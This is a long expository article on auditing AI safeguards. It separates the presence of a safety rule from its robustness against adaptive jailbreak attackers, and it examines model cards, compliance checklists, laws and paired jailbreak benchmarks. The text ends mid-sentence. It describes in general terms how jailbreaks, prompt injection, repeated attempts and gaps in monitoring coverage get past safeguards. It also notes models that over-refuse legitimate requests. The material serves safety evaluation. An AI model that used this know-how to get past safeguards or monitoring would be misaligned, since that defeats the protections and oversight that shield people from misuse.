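# Presence and Robustness of AI Safeguards as Separate Audit Questions

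## What it means for a safety rule to be present and to be robust

A safeguard on an AI system, such as a rule about what a chatbot must not help with, is present when it exists and acts on ordinary requests. It is robust to the extent that it still prevents harm when someone sets out to defeat it. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) treats the two as "related but separate system properties", because two chatbots can refuse openly harmful requests equally often and still differ widely in how easily a determined user gets past them. Whether safety auditors should therefore ask both "is the rule implemented?" and "does it hold against attackers who adapt to it?" depends on what exactly each question means.

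### How a chatbot's rules take effect

A rule is a statement of what an AI system must not do or must not help with, such as "do not help build a weapon". A safeguard is a technical measure that enforces a rule. Companies often address their rules to users in usage policies, which don't prevent misuse by themselves. The UK government's AI Security Institute recommends in *Principles for safeguard evaluation* that developers turn each rule into a requirement on the system. For example, a ban on using the model for cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent such use, and the developer specifies which attackers the requirement is meant to stop.

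The safeguard closest to the model is refusal training. A language model learns from vast amounts of text, some of it dangerous. Developers then train the model further on examples in which it declines dangerous requests, and reward it for answers that human or AI raters prefer. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, explains in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) that this changes how the model behaves but leaves what it knows in place, so someone able to retrain the model can undo the training.

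Filters run outside the model. An input filter checks the user's message before the model answers, and an output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. The simplest filters look for keywords, while more elaborate ones are language models that estimate the probability that a text contains harmful material. Filters slow the system down a little and sometimes block legitimate scientific questions.

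Account measures apply to the user rather than to individual messages. Staff and automated systems look for suspicious patterns across many conversations, and the company can then restrict or suspend the account. It can also ask for proof of identity before giving access to certain capabilities. According to the Frontier Model Forum, it is difficult to define abuse without invading privacy or flagging ordinary research.

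Large developers now use all of these together. For GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists trained refusals, classifiers that screen traffic, and later detection and disruption of abusive users. Accounts that OpenAI rates as higher risk face a stricter refusal boundary. Layering has helped, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes attackers still succeeding at a high rate, even though safeguards have become harder to bypass.

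A jailbreak is an input designed to make a system give help that its safeguards would normally block. A plain request is a harmful request that makes no attempt to get around those safeguards. Maple and colleagues separate the hazard, meaning the kind of harm at stake, from the attack, meaning the way someone tries to elicit it. Many different attacks can elicit the same hazard. A long list of subjects that a chatbot refuses to discuss covers many hazards, but it doesn't show how many attacks anyone tried.

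### What a safety audit does

In an audit, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it, a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims and gives assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. The paper argues that independent auditors should have access to non-public information at the leading AI companies, partly so that users, policymakers, investors and insurers have a reliable way to check that promised safeguards exist. It distinguishes verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures or analyses a system's properties. Verification suits the question of whether a safeguard is present, but judging its robustness also requires evaluation, because robustness can't be looked up.

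Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, also distinguish testing from auditing. A test yields observations of how a system behaved under particular conditions, and an auditor judges whether those observations are enough to support the claim. Auditors' access limits what they can judge. Some can only send queries and read the answers, some can inspect the model's internal workings, and some also see code, documents and the company's own test results. An auditor who can only send queries may learn that the chatbot refused without learning which safeguard was responsible.

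### Four levels of presence

"The safeguard exists" can mean four different things, and "do not help build a weapon" can satisfy one of them and fail the next.

The rule is *written down* if a company puts it in its usage policy and its internal safety framework. An auditor can confirm this by reading those documents. The rule fails at the next level if no engineer ever acted on it, or if the engineers implemented it for biological weapons but not for explosives.

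The safeguard is built in when the company's engineers add refusals of weapons requests to the training data and write a filter for weapons content. The evidence for this is training records, code and tests on a development version. The safeguard can still be missing from the product that people use. For example, the filter may run in the company's own app but not in the interface the company sells to other businesses. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends a separate report for each major deployment, since a company may offer the same model with different safeguards across access tiers and platforms.

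A filter for weapons requests can be switched on in the deployed product and still let some of those requests through. The auditor may have seen the live configuration, and the filter may run on every message that real customers send. But if the developer set its threshold very high to avoid annoying chemists, an open request for bomb-making instructions could pass.

*Acting on plain requests.* The auditor sends openly harmful requests to the live product and counts how often it withholds help. Maple and colleagues gave 264 unmodified harmful prompts to eight open-weight systems, whose trained parameters anyone may download, and 11.08% of the responses were unsafe. Because safeguards meet this level to different degrees, someone has to decide how low the unsafe rate must be before a safeguard counts as present.

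The tested system can also be weaker than the one in use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the model, includes jailbreak tests that OpenAI ran on the main model without its production safeguards. OpenAI states that these tests measure only one layer of protection. They provide evidence about refusal training but not about what the filters add.

A finding that a safety rule is present also goes out of date quickly, because companies change the model, the software around it and its settings. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They propose listing the conditions under which each finding stays valid and treating the finding as expired when those conditions no longer hold.

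### Robust against whom, and at what cost

Robustness is how well a safeguard prevents the harm it targets when facing a stated attacker with a stated budget. The word has no definite meaning unless both are stated. Owotogbe and colleagues call robustness "condition-specific", meaning that evidence about one kind of disturbance does not establish robustness to every other kind.

A threat model describes who the attacker is and what access, knowledge, skill and resources they have. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, divide it into goals, knowledge and capabilities, and argue that a robustness claim without a threat model is either impossible to refute or trivially false. No defence survives an attacker with no limits, who could rewrite the model's parameters. For the weapons rule, a teenager with a free account and a funded group that can download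 and retrain a model call for separate threat models, because a safeguard may do well against one and badly against the other.

The budget is how many attempts and how much time, money and computing power the attacker may use. The success criterion defines what counts as harm, which might be any answer other than a refusal, or only an answer that would help somebody build the weapon. The choice affects the results. Maple and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, StrongREJECT, which argues that yes-or-no scoring can exaggerate an attack's effectiveness, because a model may avoid refusing and still provide little of use.

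With these three in place, robustness has a formula:

R(T, b) = 1 − max P(harm | a), taken over all attacks a open to attacker T within budget b.

Here P(harm | a) is the probability that attack a produces the harmful result under the success criterion. The maximum is the probability for the attack most likely to work. R therefore ranges from 0, when some available attack always works, to 1, when no available attack ever works.

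Suppose an attacker has three possible attacks, which work 2%, 5% and 40% of the time. R is 0.60 because the best attack works 40% of the time. Averaging the three would give 0.84, but an attacker who knows which attack is best has no reason to use the others. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) makes the same criticism of standard machine learning evaluations: a score of 90% under attack gives no information about the cases that are easiest to attack, which an audit should find.

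Rare failures are another reason to use the maximum. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails on one in a billion random inputs. A tester who tries a million random inputs has less than a 0.1% chance of seeing the failure, but someone who searches for it deliberately may find it quickly.

A larger budget only adds to the attacker's options, so R never rises as b grows. Repeated attempts alone can lower R substantially. OpenAI accounts for repetition in part of its Astra testing by counting the model as successful only if it avoids unsafe assistance in all n attempts the budget allows. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of working, R would be about 0.90 after ten attempts and 0.37 after a hundred. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each failure should succeed more often than this calculation suggests.

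Published measures of robustness often differ slightly from R. In the one Carlini and colleagues give, the evaluator takes a set of ordinary inputs, finds the most damaging alteration of each within the budget, and averages the results. The attacker chooses the alteration but not the starting input. In R the attacker may choose both, which suits the weapons rule because a person who wants a weapon can ask whichever question the system handles worst.

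### Why incomplete testing flatters a safeguard

No tester can try every possible input to a chatbot, so R is almost never known exactly. Testers try some attacks and calculate R from the most effective one. An attack they didn't try may work better, so the reported R is either correct or too high. If the tester in the example above had tried only the attacks that work 2% and 5% of the time, they would have reported 0.95 instead of 0.60.

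Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) explained in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that testing an image classifier against any attack gives a lower bound on its true risk, so evaluations tend to underestimate that risk. In their experiments, one defence's accuracy fell from 75% under its original evaluation to 0% under a stronger attack, and another's fell from 75% to below 10%. These defences had stopped particular attacks from finding the harmful inputs but had not removed those inputs.

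Three things can instead make the estimate of R too low. The first is sampling error. An attack that works 10% of the time will succeed at least four times in twenty trials in about 13% of test runs, and a tester who then reports R as 0.80 or less has understated it. Picking the highest of many noisy results makes this worse. The second is scoring error. Maple and colleagues found that the language models they used as judges tended to mark safe answers as unsafe. The third is testing with attacks that the stated attacker could not carry out. Carlini and colleagues consider such attacks useful research but do not count them as breaking the defence, since its makers never claimed it would withstand them. With enough trials, accurate scoring and attacks that stay inside the threat model, incomplete testing can only overstate R.

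According to *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026), finding a failure proves a lack of robustness, but passing a targeted test suite does not certify robustness. A single successful attack shows that R is below 1, and measuring how far below requires repeated trials of the same attack. The paper also cautions that the failure rate in a search that homes in on difficult cases does not indicate the average failure rate in use.

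### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

In a fixed test, the tester chooses the prompts in advance and does not change them in response to the system. Such a test is easy to repeat and can be used to compare systems. An adaptive attacker changes approach in response to the safeguard.

An attacker can adapt to a defence before sending the first message. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is complete, by an attacker who knows the defence and is restricted only by the threat model. If the developer then changes the defence, the attacker can respond to the new version. An attacker can also adapt during the attack. OpenAI tested Astra with a fixed set of adversarial prompts, and separately with automated attackers that probed the model and adjusted their strategy to its answers over several turns.

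The prompts in the fixed part of that testing came from attacker models instructed to jailbreak earlier GPT models, so OpenAI warns that the older models' lower scores were to be expected. Some of Astra's advantage may be real robustness, and some may come from the prompts having been written to attack other models. To reduce a related problem, OpenAI drew half the prompts in each evaluation from an attacker whose output it had not used in training.

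Carlini and colleagues consider it necessary but not sufficient for a defence to resist attacks that don't take it into account, and they regard such resistance as very limited evidence of robustness. Later experience has mostly supported this view. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) describes defences for language models and other machine-learning systems that looked robust against a fixed set of attacks but broke repeatedly once attackers optimised against the deployed configuration.

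The assumption that the attacker knows the design is much older than AI. In January 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire*, set out six requirements for a cipher that an army could use over a long period. The second was that the system must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. This applied to the tables, code books or machines but not to the key, which correspondents had to be able to change at will. He reasoned that if many people held the equipment, the enemy might capture it in any engagement.

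Carlini and colleagues apply this to machine learning, arguing that a defender should not count on keeping the method secret even when attackers can only send queries. They allow a small secret if the defender can replace it easily and attackers cannot extract it by querying the system. A cipher's key is such a secret. Refusal training has no obvious counterpart, and a developer who learns of a working jailbreak has to retrain the model or adjust a filter.

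Many people who attack a commercial chatbot will know less than this assumption supposes, so an auditor may reasonably state a weaker threat model. A well-informed attacker can do anything an ignorant one can, so R against an ignorant attacker is at least as high as R against a well-informed one. But a high R against an ignorant attacker does not guarantee a high R against a well-informed one.

### Four combinations

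For the weapons rule and one stated attacker, presence and robustness combine as follows.

| | Robust against this attacker | Not robust against this attacker |
|---|---|---|
| **Present** | The chatbot refuses plain requests, and the attacker's best method rarely works | The chatbot refuses plain requests, and the attacker has a method that works |
| **Absent** | No safeguard acts, yet the attacker gets no usable help | The chatbot gives weapons help to anyone who asks |

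The same chatbot can fall into a different column when the attacker changes. A safeguard that is present but not robust is the easiest to misjudge, because it passes every test that uses only plain requests. In one government test, the safeguards took effect, but the testers then bypassed them.

When a safety rule is absent, robustness is usually low too, because under the formula a plain request is itself an attack, and any attacker can make one with almost no effort. A system that gave harmful help in response to 11% of plain requests could not have an R above 0.89 against any attacker. If the model has the knowledge and nothing restrains it, R is close to zero.

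The remaining cell of the table, absent and robust, is an odd one. A small model trained entirely on children's stories would belong there. Nobody wrote a weapons rule for it and it never refuses, but it would answer a question about nerve agents with nonsense. Its R would be close to 1, because R depends only on whether harm follows an attack, whatever the reason. Maple and colleagues call a system that does nothing "vacuously safe" and advise reading safety scores alongside capability scores.

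The case is harder when the ignorance is deliberate. Some developers remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it, a method the Frontier Model Forum lists under "capability limitation". This filtering is a technical measure that enforces a rule, so it is a safeguard even if the finished model never declines a request. An auditor who looked only for refusals would record it as absent. The children's-story model and the filtered model might give the same useless answer to a question, and an auditor would need the training records to tell that only one developer had acted on a rule.

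Safety that depends on a model's ignorance must also be assessed against a threat model. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that dangerous abilities can emerge from combinations of harmless-looking training data, and that it is difficult to filter out everything dangerous without also harming useful biological knowledge. An attacker who can retrain the model may be able to teach it the missing knowledge, a possibility that researchers have tested on models trained with filtered data. If ignorance is the only safeguard, the protection ends when the developer replaces the model with one that knows more.

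## What model cards and compliance checklists establish

Most people outside an AI company cannot read its training records or see how it has set its filters, so they have to rely on the system card, the report a developer publishes on a model or product and its safety tests. These cards now come out every few months. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is dated 1 September, and Anthropic released the next versions of both on 9 November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed the company's card for GPT-6 Astra by about eleven weeks. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) dates from October.

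All three companies describe many safeguards in these documents. Some statements are evidence that a safeguard exists, some that it works on ordinary requests, and some that it withstands attack, and a single page of a model card can mix these kinds of evidence.

### Sorting the statements

The most general statements are in the companies' safety frameworks, the severe-risk policies that underlie the model cards. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes how the company identifies capability levels at which a model could pose severe risk without further mitigations, detects that a model has reached them, and prepares a response. A framework is evidence only of written policy.

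Model cards and launch announcements describe the product more directly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has cybersecurity and biology safeguards that allow Anthropic to offer it to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Someone auditing "Claude" would therefore need to ask which of the two a customer is using.

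Outside testers sometimes publish their own results. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio, for example, tested several variants of the same model before release, some with safeguards disabled and some with the full production set (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026).

The table sorts individual statements by the strongest conclusion each one supports. It does not rank the companies.

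| Statement | Made by | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| The company identifies capability levels that call for further mitigations | Google | Written down |
| Training taught Astra not to produce disallowed biological, chemical or cyber content | OpenAI | Built in |
| Argon's mitigations include training, safeguards during use and account enforcement | Google | Built in, and switched on if the live product matches |
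| Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has additional biology and cyber safeguards | Anthropic | Switched on |
| Monitoring for misaligned actions covers some of Astra's interfaces | OpenAI | Switched on in part |
| Astra scored 0.998 for safe answers to severe biology prompts | OpenAI | Acting on mostly plain requests, model alone |
| Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of requests that an outside tester marked for refusal | OpenAI | Acting on plain requests, whole system |
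| Every production variant of GPT-6.2 Astra refused one harmful task throughout testing | SecureBio | Acting on plain requests, whole system |
| Astra refused between 91.5% and 98.3% of the prompts in five fixed jailbreak tests | OpenAI | Withstanding known attacks, model alone |
| Astra did better than earlier models against attackers that adapted over several turns | OpenAI | Withstanding a stated adaptive attacker, model alone |
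| Four outside firms found no jailbreak that met the severity criteria | OpenAI | Withstanding a stated adaptive attacker, whole system |

OpenAI deserves credit for the last two rows. Its multi-turn test, scored by the worst case as R is, used attackers held out from training. OpenAI also attacked the model together with the rest of its safeguards. Internal testers could read the model's private reasoning and the safeguard policies, which ordinary customers cannot see. One measured part of the automated work took an estimated 200,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours, excluding the attacking models' compute.

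Known jailbreaks and systematic variations on them produced no qualifying result on OpenAI's benchmark for exploits, meaning code that takes advantage of a security flaw. The search for new techniques found more jailbreaks that elicited help with writing exploits. OpenAI added mitigations and says it is still testing them. This account is more informative than a reported pass because it shows that a well-equipped attacker got past the safeguards. But OpenAI does not say in that passage how often the new jailbreaks worked or how long each took to find. For jailbreaks, then, the card's figures against adaptive attackers are for the model without its production safeguards, and its evidence about the complete system is mostly narrative.

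Auditors also need to read past a model card's first statement that a safeguard is present, because later sections may limit it. OpenAI's summary says it added misalignment monitoring, which looks for an agent acting outside its instructions, to all use of Astra with tools outside the company. The card later explains that this monitoring does not run on the Chat Completions developer interface, where the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time. On another interface, customers can send requests in a form that prevents the system from linking them into one conversation or pausing it automatically. The two passages are consistent, but an auditor who recorded only the first would miss where the safeguard can intervene and where it can only send an alert.

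Even the plain-request figures depend on who chose the requests. OpenAI measured 0.998 on its severe biology prompts and 0.970 on dual-use ones, which have both legitimate and harmful purposes. Some of those prompts came from red-teaming, so not all were plain requests. SecureBio's 82.9% came from a version of Astra with additional safeguards running, which ought to have raised the refusal rate if the requests had been the same. The two organisations must have disagreed about which requests should be refused or scored answers differently. SecureBio used its own judgement to decide which requests should be refused, and it had noted when assessing an earlier model that non-refusals can vary a lot in risk. A statement that a safeguard "acts on plain requests" should therefore come with the set of requests and the name of whoever compiled it.

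### Where the wording gets ahead of the evidence

A model can have a high refusal rate without being robust to jailbreaks, as figures in the Astra card show. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, scored 0.943 for safe answers on the severe biology prompts. On the fixed jailbreak test for severe biology, OpenAI reports that the same model withheld unsafe help only 10.3% of the time. For the older GPT-5.5, the two figures were 0.958 and 12.1%. The comparison is rough, since the prompts differed and the jailbreak prompts targeted earlier GPT models. Still, a reader who saw only the first score, under the heading "robustness", would not have known how poorly the model did on the jailbreak test.

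A high refusal rate under attack can also mislead, since a model that refuses everything would score 100%. GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model in the same family, withheld unsafe help on 87.5% of the cyber jailbreak prompts, compared with 79.8% for the larger GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI cautions that some of Luna's higher scores may come from a broader tendency to refuse, even when requests are legitimate. The GPT-6.2 models raise a similar problem. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the card, that OpenAI adjusted their refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after jailbreak resistance had fallen, which partly made up the loss. Moving a boundary may reduce harm, but readers need the over-refusal rate beside the jailbreak score to see how much of the recovery came from refusing more borderline requests.

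An average success rate can hide how often a persistent attacker succeeds. The Astra card also covers prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a web page or document to redirect an AI agent that reads it. In OpenAI's internal tests, the defence's average success rate per query rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The security company Gray Swan ran a separate benchmark of 1,810 curated attacks on Astra with safeguards enabled. It estimated that an attacker would succeed at least once within 15 attempts in 8.5% of scenarios, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The internal tests and the benchmark used different attacks, so their results are not directly comparable. But even a 0.21% failure rate would give an attacker about a 3% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 independent attempts, which readers would have to calculate themselves if the card gave only the average.

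A comparison with an older model is also weaker evidence of robustness than it sounds, because a model can be far more robust than one that failed nine attacks in ten and still be easy to break. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as "significantly more robust than its predecessors", and the card's results support this. *Path to Astra* reports that the model refuses 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The card adds a confidence interval of 88.4% to 94.4% and the caveat about older models.

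Sometimes the figure concerns a single attack. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that a new classifier in Claude Fable 5 blocked one jailbreak technique "in over 99% of cases". The technique had prompted US export controls on the models, so it was reasonable for Anthropic to block it and publish a figure. The result shows that the classifier works against that technique, but an attacker who finds it blocked will try another, and the 99% figure does not apply to other techniques.

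"The model was red-teamed" describes an activity without showing that it was done well. The Safety overview comes close to treating the activity itself as evidence when it offers OpenAI's "program of rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing and remediation" as grounds for the claim that Astra is more robust. The card supplies much of the missing detail. The four private firms worked through a testing interface that told them at which stage the safeguards had blocked an attempt. To count, a jailbreak had to get the model to do things the policies forbid, and OpenAI then measured how much of the model's ability survived. No jailbreak met those criteria. Readers can therefore see what the testers had to work with and what they were looking for, though what their failure to find a qualifying jailbreak proves is a separate question.

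The phrase "external testing" can also mislead in Google's report on Argon. The report covers mitigations in one chapter and independent external safety testing in another, on frontier safety, next to the assessment of dangerous capabilities. External testers may measure how much a model could help with a weapon, or whether its safeguards stop that help. Someone who sees "external testing" in a list of contents can tick a box without knowing which of the two took place.

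Lists of safeguard layers are also common. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* groups the company's measures under "defense in depth", from sandboxes during research to protection against misuse after release. Such a list is evidence that safeguards are present at several points. Whether the layers work together has to be tested, because an attack that gets past one may get past the next for the same reason. In biology, OpenAI tries to avoid this by training the model's refusals separately from the classifiers, so that their mistakes coincide less often. This is a sensible design, but only attacking the layers in combination can show how well it works.

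The opposite mistake is to test only the complete product. SecureBio found that an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra with its classifiers switched off rarely refused requests in a benchmark on evading biosecurity screening, although comparable variants of earlier models had refused them. The variants with production safeguards refused every time, so a tester with access only to the complete product would have missed the weak layer. SecureBio sent OpenAI its preliminary findings on 30 October, received updated configurations on 6 November and delivered its final report a week later. The updated variant refused every request on the task even without the classifiers. This case is mainly about presence, because it concerns whether refusal training acted on these requests at all. It also bears on robustness, because an attacker who got past the early variant's classifiers would have faced little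 further resistance.

Companies can also carry a safeguard claim from one model to another. OpenAI writes that GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have the same set of safeguards described in the GPT-5.6 card. That supports presence if someone checks the deployment, but the earlier test results don't carry over to the new models. OpenAI explains that activation classifiers, which detect patterns inside the model while it writes, need separate training and tuning for each model because the patterns differ. The company did rerun its fixed and multi-turn jailbreak tests on Sol and Luna.

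Model cards can go out of date even when the model keeps its name, as can any other finding that a safeguard is present. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an August 2026 change to the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, which was already in use. When those safeguards flag a biology question, the system switches to a less capable model. The change cut these switches by about 85% in Anthropic's testing, and the company expected users to notice it mostly on everyday health and educational questions. This was probably an improvement for users, but a filter that triggers less often might also let more harmful requests through, and a test from before the change could not show whether this one does. OpenAI edits its cards after publication and logs the changes, which helps an auditor establish which version a finding refers to.

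### What graders of safety documents reward

Several organisations use these documents to compare and grade companies. Their criteria matter because a company that wants a good grade will supply whatever the graders count.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the tests that seven developers each reported for one model. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, noted how detailed the reporting was, whether it included numbers with human or AI baselines, and whether the company classified the result under its safety framework. For biology and chemistry, the reporting was highly detailed for Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus, with more than ten evaluations, and moderately detailed for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The entry for DeepSeek's R1 was "None".

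These criteria reward a developer for finding out what its model can do, so a company could do well on this sheet without any safeguard. Anthropic's entry includes expert red-teaming, but in a list of dangerous-capability tests that means experts testing how much harmful help the model could give. The results still help an auditor tell whether harmful help is absent because a safeguard works or because the model lacks the knowledge.

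In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, checked the published policies of twelve companies for nine elements. All twelve included measures to prevent misuse of a deployed model, some form of accountability, and a procedure for updating the policy. Eleven covered protecting the model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft. Nine set capability thresholds, and eight gave conditions for halting development. The least common element, found in seven policies, was a commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing to avoid underestimating them.

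METR does not present this as a grading, and it warns that some of the policies differ substantially. The nine elements cover only what the policies state, and none is a test of whether the mitigations withstand attack. A policy that included such a test would get the same mark for deployment mitigations as one that included only a filter.

The passages METR quotes leave much open to interpretation. OpenAI's framework requires "robust and effective safeguards" before the company deploys a model with a High level of dangerous capability, but an auditor would need to know what OpenAI accepts as robust. Microsoft's framework rates a model as low risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it either does not respond to questions about such attacks or gives only public information. On a literal reading, a capable model that refuses the evaluators' plain requests could get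 the same rating as a model that lacks the knowledge. Microsoft is among the seven companies whose policies commit them to full elicitation of capabilities, which should prevent this if the testers get past the refusals first, but a reader could not tell from the rating alone whether they had.

*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* uses a more demanding standard. It examines whether an outsider can use cards and reports from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta to trace a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the mitigations, and finally to the remaining risk. Where an outsider can't, the public is left with "a summary of institutional judgement". Meeting this standard would not establish robustness either, because a company could document a weak test impeccably. But readers could recognise that the test was weak, and most of the slips described above would be visible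 in the card.

Assessors can apply all three approaches using only published documents, without access to the systems. Companies earn credit for reporting capability tests, writing policies and connecting claims to evidence, but under none of the approaches do they earn credit for a safeguard that withstood an adaptive attacker.

### What laws and certificates ask for

California's Senate Bill 53, as quoted by METR, requires large developers of frontier models to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer defines the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, applies mitigations, and uses third parties to assess how effective those mitigations are.

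An auditor could check much of this without anyone attempting an attack, by confirming that the framework is on the website and covers every subject on the list, and that the staff it names have carried out the procedures it describes. The law gets its force from the duty to comply with the framework, so the strength of that duty depends on what each company chose to write. If a company promises that its safeguards will withstand a stated attacker with a stated budget, it has to be able to show that they do. If it promises "appropriate safeguards", almost any filter might qualify, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to prefer the vague version. However, the law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so a company that called a safeguard robust after seeing it fail would be taking a legal risk.

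New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and an auditor could confirm publication just as easily. Illinois's SB 315 adds a duty to undergo audits. An outside auditor can discover that a company never switched on a filter its framework describes, which a reader of the company's website cannot. If the auditor checks the company's conduct against its own framework, whether the audit covers robustness depends on how the framework is worded. The auditor could confirm that red-teaming took place on schedule, that the right people received the results and that they signed the decision to release, without judging whether the red team was any good.

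The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to carry out and document adversarial testing. An auditor therefore cannot honestly tick this item if nobody tried to make the model fail. However, the Act does not set a success rate that the model must achieve. The testing requirement also refers to the model, while many of the most important safeguards are outside it. A provider could meet the documentation requirement with records of a fixed set of old jailbreaks.

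The code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, is more specific, though much of it concerns process. Measure 4.1, which METR quotes, requires signatories to define measurable tiers of systemic risk in terms of model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. An auditor can verify by reading that the tiers have been defined. Measure 5.1, by contrast, calls for safety mitigations that are sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks (further training meant to undo a safeguard). It also requires signatories to consider how they release the model, which affects who can fine-tune it.

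Here the second audit question, robustness, appears in the text of a regulatory document. Neither a list of filters nor a refusal rate on plain requests answers it. The measure does not define "sufficiently" by an attacker budget or a maximum success rate, so the company proposes what is sufficient and the regulator has to decide whether to accept it. An auditor could avoid this problem by checking only that the company had written a justification, but that would establish only the presence of an argument for robustness.

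ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems, is further from the product. It covers the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews through which an organisation runs its work on AI. Certification shows that an outside body found that these arrangements met the standard. The organisation must define how it verifies and validates its AI systems, but it chooses the methods and criteria itself. An auditor can therefore confirm the policy, the risk register, the internal audits and the minutes of management reviews without attacking any model.

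Certificates tend to lose this context when companies summarise them. In a list of its achievements in responsible AI, Google (2025) stated that it had certified the Gemini app, Google Cloud and Google Workspace through the ISO/IEC 42001 process. For the Gemini app, this is a finding about how Google manages the app, but a customer could easily read it as a finding about how the app behaves. Good management makes it more likely that someone will notice and repair a failing safeguard, so the certificate has some value as evidence, but it cannot support a figure for R against anyone.

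### The case for checklists

Checklists are still useful. Establishing whether a safeguard is present is worthwhile in itself, and few methods do it better.

Model cards and compliance checklists take relatively little work to review. METR compared twelve companies by reading what they had published. By contrast, the part of Astra's automated red-teaming that OpenAI measured would have taken a single A100 chip almost 23 years. Few auditors or regulators have that much computing power, and hardly any could repeat the exercise for every model on the market. A checklist can also cover small developers whose models nobody will red-team.

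They also make it possible to compare companies. Attack results are hard to compare because each company uses its own attackers, budgets and judges. OpenAI warns that even its own safety scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with the latest ones, since its policies, datasets and graders keep changing. A question like "Did the company publish a framework?" means the same thing for every company. The answers give less detail than attack results, but a buyer or a legislator can use them.

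A requirement is also easier to enforce when someone can check it by looking. A regulator can prove that a company failed to publish a document or ignored a procedure it had promised to follow. To prove that a safeguard is not robust enough, the regulator has to defend its choice of attacker, the attacker's budget and its definition of harm, probably against a company with more expertise and a strong interest in the outcome. Until there is more agreement on those choices, rules about presence may be the ones that have consequences for companies that break them.

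Most importantly, checklists reveal what is missing. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, despite having promised at a summit in Seoul the year before to disclose its models' capabilities, limitations and risk assessments. On 2 April a spokesperson had told the magazine that the model had been tested before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later Google still hadn't published one. Anyone with a list of Google's promises could check this without access to the model or skill in attacking it.

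The same applies inside a product. If an auditor finds that a filter is not running on one of the interfaces a company sells, the company can fix the problem the same day, without hiring a red team to attack the filter there. It makes sense to confirm that a safeguard is switched on before spending months measuring how well it resists experts. A cross on the checklist can be enough to judge that deployment, but a tick doesn't show whether the safeguard withstands attacks. The easiest way to start testing that is to send the system the same harmful requests twice, once plainly and once with a known attack.

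## Fixed tests of the same requests with and without known attacks

The test without attacks is a refusal benchmark. Its makers write a list of harmful requests, send each one to a system without disguising it, and judge every answer. The score is the share of requests for which the system gave no harmful help. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Do-Not-Answer* page describes a typical case. Researchers sent six language models 939 undisguised requests that a system ought to refuse, and labelled each answer as harmful or harmless.

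A high score is good evidence that a safeguard acts on plain requests, at least those like the ones in the list. It is weak evidence of anything more, because nobody in the test tried to get past the safeguard. A system that refuses 99% of plain requests might have an R of 0.99 or 0.05.

A benchmark's name doesn't always show whether it tests the presence of safeguards or their robustness. The original HarmBench applies 16 attack methods to its harmful requests. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page, Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard sends the requests directly and uses a different judge. A company that quotes a "HarmBench score" could be reporting either, so an auditor has to ask which version the company ran.

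### Pairing each request with its attacked version

In a paired test, testers send a harmful request plainly, then apply a known attack to it and send the result to the same system under the same settings. The same judge scores both answers by the same rules. Running a refusal benchmark and then an unrelated jailbreak test doesn't allow the same comparison, because the requests, the judge and the definition of harm may all differ between the two.

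MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, introduced this design in the first release of its jailbreak benchmark in October 2025, together with a measure called the resilience gap:

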